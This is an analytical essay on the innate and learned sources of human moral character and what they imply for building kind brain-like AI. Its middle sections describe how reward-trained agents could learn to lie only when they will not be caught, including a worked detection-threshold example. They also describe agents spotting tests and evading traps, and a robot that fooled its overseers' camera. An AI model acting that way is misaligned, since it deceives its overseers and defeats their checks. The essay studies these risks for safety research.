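# Innate and Acquired Sources of Human Moral Character, and What They Imply for Brain-Like AI

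## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Moral character is the set of lasting dispositions that lead a person to care, or not care, about other people. Caring here means feeling for them, helping them, regretting harm to them and holding to principles about how to treat them. Philosophers have argued for centuries over how much of moral character comes from human nature and how much from upbringing. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, puts Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau at opposite ends of the range of opinion, Hobbes for expecting a "war of all against all" wherever no state kept order and Rousseau for his noble savage. A different tradition, which includes John Locke and David Hume, holds that all ideas come from experience. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes its lasting appeal to the implication that the right upbringing might make people as good as anyone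 could wish. Psychologists, geneticists and neuroscientists now investigate the question by studying twins, adopted children, infants and patients with brain damage.

AI research has given the dispute over whether moral character is innate or acquired a practical form. If engineers built a machine that learns the way a human brain does and raised it among people and their books, would it care about people, as most children raised that way do? Those who credit the upbringing will expect the machine to turn out roughly like the child, while those who credit something in the child's brain will want to know whether the engineers included it.

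Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) modelled on the brain will have a "reward function slot" in its source code. An AGI is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes the goals the system develops. Programmers can put any reward function in the slot, and Byrnes expects the wrong one to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare. He says nobody yet knows what the right one is.

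### Learning systems and drives

The word "architecture" causes trouble in this debate. It takes in everything built in before learning begins, and that includes two things that can come apart. One is a general learning system, the machinery that finds patterns, makes predictions and forms plans. The other is a set of innate drives, responses fixed by the genes that make some states rewarding or aversive without any learning. (Innate does not mean unalterable. Carruthers, who uses the word to mean simply "unlearned", points out that bitter tastes are innately aversive and that people can nevertheless come to enjoy them.)

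Engineers routinely separate how a system learns from what it is rewarded for. The same learning program can become strong at chess or at Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work, humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. A machine could therefore learn exactly as people do without having any human drives.

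Byrnes's influential version of this distinction divides the brain itself into two parts. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a chapter of his online series that he revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90 percent of the brain's volume to what he calls the Learning Subsystem. This includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10 percent. He calls most of the remainder, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It runs the reflexes that an animal needs from birth. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The Steering Subsystem also sends the rest of the brain the signals, including reward, that determine what the animal learns to do. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*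 (2016) had already suggested that the cortex may have evolved as a trainable module, with older structures directing the training.

The division rests on the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, which is that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start with no useful content and acquire all of it within a lifetime. Byrnes compares them to an artificial neural network with random starting weights, whose outputs are garbage until training improves them. The genes still supply the learning rules, the rules for turning stored knowledge into output, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes spends a good part of the chapter correcting the easy misreading that nature counts for little.

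Learning from scratch also doesn't have to mean learning from the surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but contains no instructions for producing one. The bird practises by trial and error until its song meets the brainstem's standard, and everyone would rightly call the result innate. Human kindness could work the same way. Each child would learn it, but innate drives would determine what counts as success.

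### The dispute over learning from scratch

Byrnes admits that it is hard to say how many neuroscientists would accept the hypothesis, because few of them pose the question in these terms. He counts Randall O'Reilly and other computational neuroscientists as likely allies, and evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Pinker as likely opponents. As Carruthers notes, everyone accepts some innate learning mechanisms, since "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn." The two camps disagree about whether there are a few general mechanisms or many, each specialised for a domain such as language or inferring other people's mental states.

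In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues the opposing view that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, and that animals start life with highly structured wiring that lets them learn very fast. A colt can walk within hours of birth. When foster mothers of one deer-mouse species rear pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Byrnes can accept these cases because his hypothesis allows the brainstem and hypothalamus to produce innate behaviour or to reward the animal for learning it. He objects that Zador treats the whole brain as a single unit.

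Zador's examples from the cortex are harder to fit into this account. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them, and primates have a specific patch of cortex for recognising faces. But a brainstem detector might explain the preference, and it could train the cortex by drawing the animal's gaze to faces. Zador himself describes the innate part as scaffolding, which experience fills with particular faces.

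Both sides also appeal to the size of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that the complexity of the brain's wiring exceeds the genome's capacity by a factor of at least a million, so the genes cannot list every connection. Zador concludes that they carry compressed rules for wiring. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use artificial networks to study how a simple genome could specify a complex circuit that works with minimal learning. In one such model, a small network represents the genome and generates the connection strengths of a larger network.

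Byrnes takes the same mismatch as a reason to expect random wiring. The adult cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and he doubts that a genome of under one gigabyte could specify the connections of each. If the fine wiring is random, the next stage has to learn how to use it. The argument is good for the cerebellum but applies less widely in the cortex, where many but not all areas have such cells.

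Two recent experiments seem to count against the hypothesis, though neither settles much. In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025), van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded from organoids, tiny laboratory models of brain tissue, and found neurons firing in structured sequences without any experience of the outside world. Slices of newborn mouse cortex produced similar patterns, but cortical cells that had lost their original arrangement did not, which suggests that the tissue's layout produces them. UC Santa Cruz (2025) went well beyond the data in announcing the result as a sign that the brain comes with instructions for navigating the world. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for an innate layout that produces orderly firing. The sequences would begin to count against it if they did something useful for an animal before any learning.

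The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* describes the other experiment, in which Clíona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 101 two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, birds and shopping carts. In the ventral visual cortex, pictures from the same category evoked more similar activity than pictures from different categories, and the patterns correlated with those of adults. A neighbouring region that supports shape perception showed no such grouping. According to Nature Asia, the study raises the question of how much early cortical organisation is present from birth. The study cannot answer that question, because the babies had already had two months of visual experience. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had four million waking seconds to learn from.

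On the other side, Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. An essay in Asterisk also cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where Byrnes would expect to find evolved, specialised machinery. The essay is friendly to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details", which seems fair.

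The outcome affects where researchers should look for the innate part of moral character. If Byrnes is right, whatever is innate in human kindness lies in the drives and in the general design of the learning system, and engineers could in principle copy it without copying any cortical content. If Zador is closer to the truth, some of it may lie in the cortex's initial wiring, which would make it harder to copy.

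### Why people differ, and why people care at all

Researchers can ask why one person is kinder than another, or why human beings have moral concern at all. Only causes that vary from person to person can explain the differences, so an explanation of them leaves out any cause that everyone shares, however much moral concern depends on it. An explanation of why humans have moral concern need not include anything that makes one person kinder than another.

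People usually confuse the two by misunderstanding heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait within a given population that goes with genetic differences. In its simplest form, it is the fraction $V_G / V_P$, the variance due to genes divided by the total variance in the trait (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Heritability*). *How heritability misleads about race* (Block, 1995) shows that a trait can be genetically determined but have low heritability, or be highly heritable without being genetically determined. Genes give nearly everyone five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low, because most exceptions come from accidents or problems in the womb, such as exposure to thalidomide. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it went with a chromosomal difference, though nobody's genes determined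 earrings in the way they determine fingers.

In the limiting case, a population of clones, every trait has a heritability of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* points out that it would be absurd to suppose a person's traits changed from innate to acquired when that person joined the population.

Concern for others might resemble the number of fingers people have, with genes building it into nearly everyone and circumstance producing most of the differences. Or culture might give it to nearly everyone, while genes account for how readily each person takes it up. Twin and adoption studies measure why people differ. A person designing a machine mostly needs to know why nearly everyone has this concern at all, since the machine may lack something that every human in those studies had.

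### The parts of moral character

Tests measure only parts of moral character, and a person can have a lot of one part and little of another. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings, as when someone winces at a stranger's injury. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. A good con artist, for example, has plenty of cognitive empathy but may have very little affective empathy.

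Helping is behaviour, so an observer can count it, but people also help to win approval or to collect a favour later. Guilt is distress at having caused harm. Adults can report it, but in small children researchers have to rely on signs such as an attempt to mend something the child broke. Psychologists refer to callousness in childhood as callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. They study these traits as a precursor of psychopathy, often using ratings by parents and teachers. Endorsed moral principles are the ones a person professes when asked.

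Each is studied through a different kind of evidence. Infants cannot state a principle or describe their guilt, so research on them relies on what they look at, when they cry and whom they help. Language models can state principles fluently, but this does not show whether they have anything like affective empathy. Some people with psychopathic traits can also answer questions about right and wrong correctly while caring little about the answers. A finding that culture shapes which principles people endorse therefore does not by itself show where the capacity for guilt comes from.

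### Machines called brain-like

The label "brain-like" covers several kinds of machine, which would inherit different things from humans. A whole brain emulation would be a simulation of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's behaviour. Brain-like AI, in Byrnes's sense, uses the same main algorithms as the human brain, whatever hardware it runs on and whether its makers copied those algorithms or reinvented them. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in hardware, but the programs they run need not resemble human thought. Some writers also use "neuromorphic" for AI that imitates the brain's computations.

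Engineers might build a brain-like AI that isn't a copy of any particular person and raise it among people and their books. There are three main views of what it would come to value. The first is that it won't care about people, however good its upbringing, unless its builders give it social drives to begin with. The second is that people learn most of their values from simple rewards and the culture around them, so a machine that learned as they do could acquire those values in much the same way. The third, which is closer to a plan, is that engineers should find out which social drives humans have, build them into the machine, and then raise it among people.

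## View one: no upbringing works without built-in social drives

People who hold this view agree that upbringing matters, but they think it works only because children have built-in social drives. Parents supply affection, rules and examples, and the child's brain turns them into a conscience. This happens in nearly every family, so people rarely notice the brain's role. A machine without these drives could have the same upbringing and still not care about anyone.

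### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science fiction plot he had heard second-hand. A spaceship crew captures an alien vessel that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries off the lever that controls this power and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery would still be on the alien vessel. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to make an AI kind by giving it nice parents.

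It is easy to make the mistake of crediting moral character to upbringing alone. Anyone can compare children whose parents treated them well with children whose parents treated them badly, but few people ever see a child who lacks the ordinary human response to good treatment. Comparisons between people don't reveal causes that everyone shares, such as the genes that give us five fingers on each hand.

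Yudkowsky adds from evolutionary biology that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also detect the cold and connect the detector to the fur. Someone who saw only the cold and the coat might conclude that the weather alone produced the coat. By the same reasoning, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly has more built-in machinery than one who would have been kind anyway.

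Children's responses also don't always resemble the treatment they receive. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages, which arise when children who hear a mixture of rudimentary languages grow up speaking a fully grammatical one. Unconditional indulgence can produce a spoiled child, while many abused children grow up to be decent adults. He suggests that natural selection favoured returning kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, much like Tit for Tat, a game theory strategy that copies the other player's last move.

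Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Kind treatment makes children kind only because their brains respond to it in a particular way.
2. That response depends on machinery that evolved in humans. Neither the treatment nor intelligence in general would produce it.
3. A machine will have such machinery only if its builders, or some process they set up, put it there.
4. Copying the upbringing does not put it there.
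5. Therefore a machine that gets only the upbringing will not become kind, except by luck.

This view allows for a kind machine. Yudkowsky is confident that silicon could do whatever brain tissue does, but he thinks the builders would have to design the machine's response to upbringing. He also thinks niceness that depended on good parenting would be harder to design than niceness that didn't. An AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips will still have that goal after being raised by loving parents.

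The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and Yudkowsky's examples support only a weak version of it. He invites readers to try "raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college". Both would fail, but fish and lizards lack human learning ability as well as human social drives, so the failures don't show which of the two mattered. The point about fur coats is also weaker for an animal that learns well. Someone who has learned to multiply doesn't need a separate mechanism for each pair of numbers, and a general ability to learn might likewise account for returning kindness for kindness, along with thousands of other responses.

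The essay is also dated here. It describes programmers writing an AI's emotional reactions line by line, whereas developers now train their systems and get a lot of behaviour that nobody wrote. Yudkowsky's answer is that the word "learning" makes the problem sound easier than it is, because something has to determine what a learner comes to want from its experience. That seems right, but a handful of simple rewards or an elaborate set of instincts could do this, and the argument fits both equally well.

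### The New Soviet Man

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the institute's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page in the book's online supplement, lists traits that humans take for granted, such as having a sense of humour and getting angry when shoved, and warns that an AI won't necessarily have any of them. Cruelty and kindness both belong on the list. Some children learn to be cruel and others learn to be kind, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the human brain is predisposed to both.

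They cite the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless and altruistic "New Soviet Man" as evidence that upbringing cannot simply overrule human nature. They say the attempt failed because human psychology was less malleable than the Soviets thought.

The ideal of the "new man" was older than the Soviet state, and it changed under Soviet rule. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces it to the nineteenth-century Russian intelligentsia, and in particular to Nikolai Chernyshevsky's 1863 novel *What Is to Be Done?*, which Lenin credited with setting him on his path. Krylova (2019) argues in *A History of the "Soviet"* that the militant collectivist New Man belonged to the 1920s. By the mid-1930s, officials and journalists were promoting a "Soviet personality", marked by education, a profession and personal self-realisation. When Stalin edited the Communist youth league's new membership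 rules in 1936, he crossed out "proletarian" and wrote "nonaffiliated". If Krylova is right, the Soviet state tried to raise selfless people for only part of its seventy years, so the whole period can't be counted as a failed attempt.

Historians also disagree about how deeply the effort affected people. Sheila Fitzpatrick, one of the two historians whose books the New York Review essay compares, stresses performance. She describes Soviet citizens who learned to "speak Bolshevik" in letters and petitions to survive and get ahead, some of whom became accomplished con men. But she says explicitly that their inner lives are not her concern. Jochen Hellbeck looked for evidence of those inner lives in diaries from the Stalin years and found people sincerely trying to remake themselves.

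One of the diarists was Stepan Podlubny, the son of a peasant whom the state had deported as a "kulak", a supposed exploiter. He hid his origins in Moscow and used his diary to root out what he took to be his father's psychology. When a letter arrived begging help for an aunt's starving children, he noted that for some reason it made him smile. According to Hellbeck, this effort failed after the police arrested Podlubny's mother in December 1937. He turned against Stalin, calling him "our Russian Nero", but still judged himself a failure by the Soviet ideal.

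Hellbeck closely studies only four diarists, too few to show what happened to a whole population. Their diaries do show that the indoctrination took hold of some people more firmly than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, and that Podlubny lost his faith at least as much because of persecution as because of human nature. This was also nothing like a controlled experiment, since people lived through terror and famine while they were being indoctrinated.

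The example is also weak as an argument about AI, because if Soviet citizens stayed selfish in spite of their schooling, that is evidence that selfishness is built in but little evidence about whether kindness is. The diaries may support view one better than the supposed failure does. Zinaida Denisevskaya, a lonely provincial schoolteacher, disliked the Bolsheviks at first but ended up exulting, at a Labor Day march, that she was "a drop in the sea". She had envied the activists their comradeship. The state's message seems to have won her over partly because she longed to belong, and a machine without that longing would have had no reason to join the march.

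### Empathy as an evolutionary accident

*Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the supplement, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the missing machinery to arise in an AI by itself. They start with why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Our ancestors needed to predict what their allies and rivals would do. Brains are very hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain similar to the others' and could use it as a template by pretending to be the other person. As a side effect, imagining someone's pain set off some of the feelings that go with pain, and this became part of the basis for human sympathy.

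Yudkowsky and Soares think later steps were just as haphazard. Feelings for friends, lovers and relatives merged into a general goodwill before humans were clever enough to handle these relationships by explicit reasoning. A species that got good at mathematics before it formed large groups might have calculated degrees of kinship instead. They think culture added further accidents, and they doubt that the movement against slavery can be explained without the Christian belief that God made all human beings. They also point out that such ideas acted on brains of a particular kind.

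They argue that an AI has no such shortcut. Developers train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connection strengths to reduce its errors. It starts with no humanlike brain to use as a template and no body that can be hurt. It has to learn about people as it would learn about any other complicated object, and it can become very good at predicting them without sharing their pain.

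Yudkowsky and Soares call this story a guess, and concede that the truth is probably more complicated and may go back long before primates. In an earlier essay in his Sequences, Yudkowsky separated two parts of the story. He used "empathy" to mean using one's own brain to model someone else's, and treated sympathy as something further. His "empathy" is close to what psychologists call cognitive empathy, which con artists have plenty of, so it can't lead automatically to sympathy, even in humans.

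Applying the story to brain-like AI raises a more awkward problem, because Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism on the differences between an AI and a human brain. If sympathy is a side effect of modelling one brain with another of the same design, then a machine that uses the brain's algorithms might develop some sympathy without having it built in. Beren Millidge goes further in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He argues that feeling others' emotions as one's own arises by default from the way mammals learn, so it did not have to evolve for its social benefits, and that evolution has often reduced it.

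Byrnes replied to Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default* with the example of tofu and feta. The two look alike, but people can easily love one and dislike the other, since a brain that learns from rewards can learn to value similar things differently. Likewise, a person can learn to care about their own toe and not someone else's. While a learner still confuses the two, some of its concern for its own toe will probably spill over to the other person's, but further learning should gradually remove this spillover unless something rewards it. This is plausible as an account of reinforcement learning, though it doesn't establish how quickly a brain would lose the spillover. Even on Millidge's account, a brain-like AI with no body would share few of the feelings it was supposed to pick up from people, and it might sympathise most readily with other copies of itself.

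### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable brain-like agent will, by default, not just lack kindness but lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Suppose such an agent can build up a company over several years, or invent a new branch of science. Picking actions at random would essentially never achieve this, so the agent must find the right ones some other way. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. Either the agent copies skilled humans, in which case he does not expect ruthlessness by default, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

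A brain-like agent would combine reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever has led to reward, with planning, in which it uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. Both methods search for the actions that score best on an objective, so the agent could use any means that the objective does not penalise, including means its designers would find appalling. For example, an agent whose objective is to make a person happy has a reason to drug that person. Byrnes accepts the use of ruthless optimisers for playing chess or designing chips, where they can do little harm.

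Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that punishing an agent for lying wouldn't solve the problem. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Overseers using such a function can penalise the lies they detect, but a lie that fools them scores as well as the truth, or better if it makes the agent's work look good. The agent's experience therefore favours honesty only where a lie would be caught.

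Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say that an undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, a detected lie costs 10 points, and the probability of detection is $p$. The average gain from lying is then

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 1/11. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 1/101 but doesn't remove it. An agent that can estimate its chances of detection will learn to be choosy about its lies, and "it is bad to lie" has become "it is bad to be caught lying".

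Byrnes doubts that the agent will settle on plain honesty just because it is the simpler rule. Game-playing systems already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, so a capable agent should have no trouble learning an exception to honesty. He also doubts that overseers can solve the problem with traps that tempt the agent to misbehave where they are sure to catch it. He compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail but still wants to get out, so nobody would expect him to stay in his cell if the guards vanished and the gate stood open.

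Byrnes admits that his argument is not airtight. He identifies a strategy that would earn more reward, but learning algorithms often miss the best strategy, especially in a setting as complicated as the real world. An agent that became honest early in training might seldom try the lies that would teach it that dishonesty earns more reward. So the argument gives a reason to expect trouble from this kind of training but doesn't show that trouble is certain, although the phrase "ruthless sociopath" in Byrnes's title suggests more certainty.

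### Objectives with social content

Byrnes can seem to assume his conclusion. An agent that pursues an objective by any means will disregard people if the objective leaves them out, but reinforcement learning doesn't require an objective that leaves them out. Byrnes himself describes humans as reinforcement learners who plan, and most humans are not ruthless.

Byrnes accepts all of this and draws the opposite moral. Humans are not ruthless because evolution supplied the social content, in the form of innate drives that make other people's feelings and opinions matter to them. Nobody has yet worked out how to write the equivalent for a machine. "By default" therefore describes the present state of engineering: it means what happens if programmers fill the reward slot with the kinds of function they know how to write. Read that way, the claim is much less strange than it first sounds, and it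 would lapse as soon as someone wrote a better function. (Byrnes is trying to.)

It isn't enough for an AI's objective to mention people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers an agent that finds it rewarding when others feel pleasure. With no other drive to restrain it, the agent would strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He thinks that pride and the wish for approval restrain sympathy in humans, but he isn't sure how far to trust those either. He reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. If human honesty depends on that picture, the same drives might fail in an AI so powerful that nobody could catch it. He also sees reasons for hope, since people can care how they would look to a fictional character, whom they could never impress.

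One commenter on the February essay thought Byrnes had exaggerated how special evolution's role was. The commenter argued that people are good at reading one another, and that anyone who only pretended to care about their friends would end up with fewer of them. Natural selection favoured people who seemed like trustworthy allies, and it produced people who mostly are trustworthy. In the commenter's view, developers could apply the same pressure by having equally capable AIs judge whether an agent's conduct was deceptive, and the details of the human mechanism would then hardly matter.

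Byrnes answered that a sufficiently clever schemer can act like an honest agent whenever honesty benefits it and stop when it doesn't. Humans evolved real affection partly because evolution couldn't install a pure drive to have grandchildren, and because humans don't plan far enough ahead to have made much use of one. He also said that the analogy misplaces the selection pressure, because evolution selected among reward functions over many generations, whereas programmers normally write a reward function and then train the agent on it.

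That last point seems to me more convincing as a description of current practice than as a prediction, because developers could also search over reward functions, however much computation that might take. They would still need a way to tell agents that care from agents that only act as if they do, and Byrnes expects a superintelligent agent to notice when it is being tested.

### How much has to be built in

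Yudkowsky and Byrnes agree that upbringing depends on something already being there, but they differ on what it is. Yudkowsky draws on Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker, evolutionary psychologists whom Byrnes expects to reject learning from scratch. Yudkowsky describes the human response to parenting as "sloppy, noisy" and says it works at all only because of millions of years of trial and error. Engineers would find that very hard to copy. Byrnes places the social drives in the brain's reward function, alongside pain, hunger and, according to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), dozens of other things. A list of a few dozen items would be much more manageable, if someone could identify them.

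The arguments for view one show that a mind with no responsiveness to people would not acquire any from being treated well. They don't settle whether it would be enough for a mind to find human company pleasant and human distress unpleasant, with culture supplying the rest.

Byrnes's favourite illustration of unforced kindness is Alice, an imaginary retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter and certain that nobody will ever know how she behaves. He predicts that more than 90 percent of people in her position would try to comfort the daughter. He is surely right, though the case is hypothetical. A commenter objected that parental instincts are a special case, and that plenty of people neglect their ageing parents. If the objection holds, the example reveals only a drive to care for one's own children, and an AI has no children. Whether broader sociability would be enough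 is easier to study in social animals, such as hand-raised wolves and chimpanzees.

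## View two: values are mostly learned, from simple rewards and from culture

People who hold this view agree that a learner needs something built in that makes some experiences better than others. They think it can be fairly simple, such as a dislike of pain and some pleasure in being held or smiled at. A child who starts with that and grows up among people will learn to value friendship and fairness much as it learns everything else.

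### What genes can reach

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot specify most human values directly, even if doing so would have been useful. In his example, programmers want an AI to value trees. They might write a function that looks inside the AI's model of the world, counts the trees the AI believes exist and gives a higher score for a higher count. To write it, they would need to know which part of the network represents trees. But the AI learns what a tree is during training, and nobody can say beforehand which connections will hold the concept. It is hard to find even in a trained network.

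Turner thinks the same problem arises for the genome. Children acquire the idea of death over several years, somewhere in a network shaped by their own experience. Genes could make people fear death through a circuit that detects thoughts about death, but only if those thoughts occurred in a predictable place in the brain. The same goes for thoughts about fairness, family or being swindled.

The senses are different, because the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in much the same place in everyone. Genes could connect those cells to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers reward. People might likewise learn to fear snakes easily just because their visual system draws their attention to snakelike shapes. Turner concludes that genes fix the learning system and some simple responses, and that human values develop from these.

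This requires learned concepts to form in unpredictable places. It doesn't require the cortex to learn everything from scratch, though Turner thinks it probably does. One might object that all primates have a patch of cortex for recognising faces, which suggests that the places are predictable. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that detected thoughts about people only in the usual place would miss them in someone born blind, yet blind people care about others. He put the chance that evolution had found some way to detect such thoughts at under 4 percent, raised his estimate to 8 percent after talking to another researcher, and later cut it to 3 percent.

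Those odds look too confident, because genes may be able to pick out a concept without knowing where it is. One of Turner's readers gave the example of imprinting. A newly hatched duckling has a rough innate detector for something like a mother. For a short time after hatching, the detector tends to respond just when the duckling is looking at its actual mother, and the duckling's attachment can then transfer to the much richer picture of her that it is learning. Another reader pointed out that animals had systems for managing hunger and danger long before they had large learning brains, and that genes could connect learned concepts to those systems through bodily sensations. Turner thought this sounded right and said that such possibilities made him less certain. (The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects on other grounds, from the heritability of values.)

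The argument makes it unlikely that genes specify values in detail, but it allows for simple cues that evolution selected because they reliably lead to a particular attachment. Imprinting could be an example for either side, because it combines a crude trigger with learning, which fits view two, but is also an innate social drive.

### From a smile to a friendship

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, proposed shard theory, an account of how crude rewards could turn into values. Turner was working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), illustrates the theory with a friend's smile.

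Suppose a person decides to visit a friend and tells a joke. The friend smiles, and seeing the smile triggers a reward in the person's brain. The brain then performs credit assignment, the process by which a learning system strengthens whatever led to a reward. This strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to visit and the idea of telling the joke, and makes similar thoughts more likely in similar situations. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out the friend's company when the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner call this a shard, meaning a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations.

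Shards can come to influence behaviour in a wider range of situations than the original reward covered. A baby who enjoys juice first learns to grab the pouch, then to look for it, and eventually to work out where it might be. An older child has many shards, which compete when they favour different plans, such as getting juice or playing with a friend. What the child does depends on which shard has more influence at the time.

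On this account, reward shapes what people want but isn't necessarily what they want. Someone with a friendship shard cares about the friend, and might well refuse a drug that gave them the pleasure of being smiled at without the friend. Byrnes's imaginary agent with the heroin drips searches for whatever its reward function scores most highly, whereas Pope and Turner expect a learner to choose among plans using the values it has already formed. Most of the plans Byrnes's agent would consider would never occur to that learner.

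*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later review of the psychology, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian on principle changes their attitude to dishes they have never tasted. This gap matters for a theory of moral character because people are supposed to apply moral principles to new situations. Pope gave a partial answer on the podcast AXRP in 2023, saying that people also have preferences about their own preferences, which come partly from what others approve of. Most people want to stay good, whereas a programmer may not mind whether they stay better at Python than at JavaScript.

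Pope thinks the best way to give an AI human values is to have it form them by the same process people do. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the original more exactly in every respect the camera records, but a painter's copy also has brushstrokes and the smell of paint. Anyone who can't list everything that matters about the original should therefore hire the painter. Nobody can make such a list for human values, and Pope worries most about the parts nobody has thought of.

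He also thinks that engineers are already close to the right process. The brain mostly learns to predict what it will sense next, with rewards steering the result, and developers train language models mainly to predict text, then use a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. If he is right, programmers need to choose good rewards and suitable experiences for the AI and let its values grow, without having to write those values down. But a defender of view one could accept the comparison with painting and add that the human process includes human social drives, so a copy without them would be missing something important.

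Another of Turner's readers shared Byrnes's worry that when rewards depend on human approval, an AI can earn them by fooling people. In one well-known case, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Turner answered that a reward doesn't always strengthen the lesson an outsider would draw from it. If an AI wrongly convinces people that it has saved a life, credit assignment might strengthen its tendency to deceive, or some other thought it was having at the time. He also pointed out that humans are the only known case of an intelligence acquiring human-compatible values. If they did so through something like this process, anyone who expects it to fail in machines has to explain why it works in people. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would say it works because people have the right innate drives.

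### Learned empathy

Pope and Turner drew largely on machine learning. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a similar case in *Empathy is not in our genes*, using experiments on babies, adults and animals. She defines empathy as matching another person's emotion, as when one person's sadness makes another person sad. She separates the automatic catching of a feeling from the slower processes of interpreting it and deciding what to do about it. Heyes argues that babies learn the automatic part, the core of affective empathy, by association, as a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell. Most researchers assume that this part is innate.

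A crying baby hears itself cry while it feels distressed, so it comes to link the sound with the feeling. Facial expressions are harder to link with feelings because babies can't see their own faces, so they need other people's help. Caregivers copy babies' expressions all day long, so the baby sees a smile while it is happy and a frown while it is cross. The baby also learns when people around it react to the same event, as when a loud noise startles everyone in the room. Once it has learned enough of these links, seeing someone else's expression brings on some of the feeling.

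Heyes cites figures to show that babies get plenty of practice. In the Western families observed, babies spent about 65 percent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During that time, one of them matched the other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79 percent of cases the adult copied the baby. At those rates, a baby awake for ten hours a day is copied about 300 times.

Those who think empathy is innate often point out that newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry. In the first three days of life, they cry more at this sound than at equally loud white noise, a computer's imitation of crying or the cries of an infant chimpanzee. Heyes replies that newborns have heard a good deal of their own crying by then. They respond less to the cries of older babies, which sound less like their own, and in one study they responded most strongly to recordings of themselves. Another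 study found the opposite, which Heyes attributes to novelty, since those babies had heard their own cries only 30 seconds before the test. She may be right, but one study on each side is weak evidence for either theory.

Her evidence from older learners is better. Rats and mice freeze when they see another animal get a shock only if they have had one themselves. In a 1982 experiment on human adults, researchers repeatedly paired the sight of someone in distress with something pleasant for the person watching. After 16 trials, the watchers' faces and bodies showed indifference to the other person's feelings, or reactions that the experimenters called "envious" and "sadistic". An innate mechanism for matching feelings ought to be harder to reverse.

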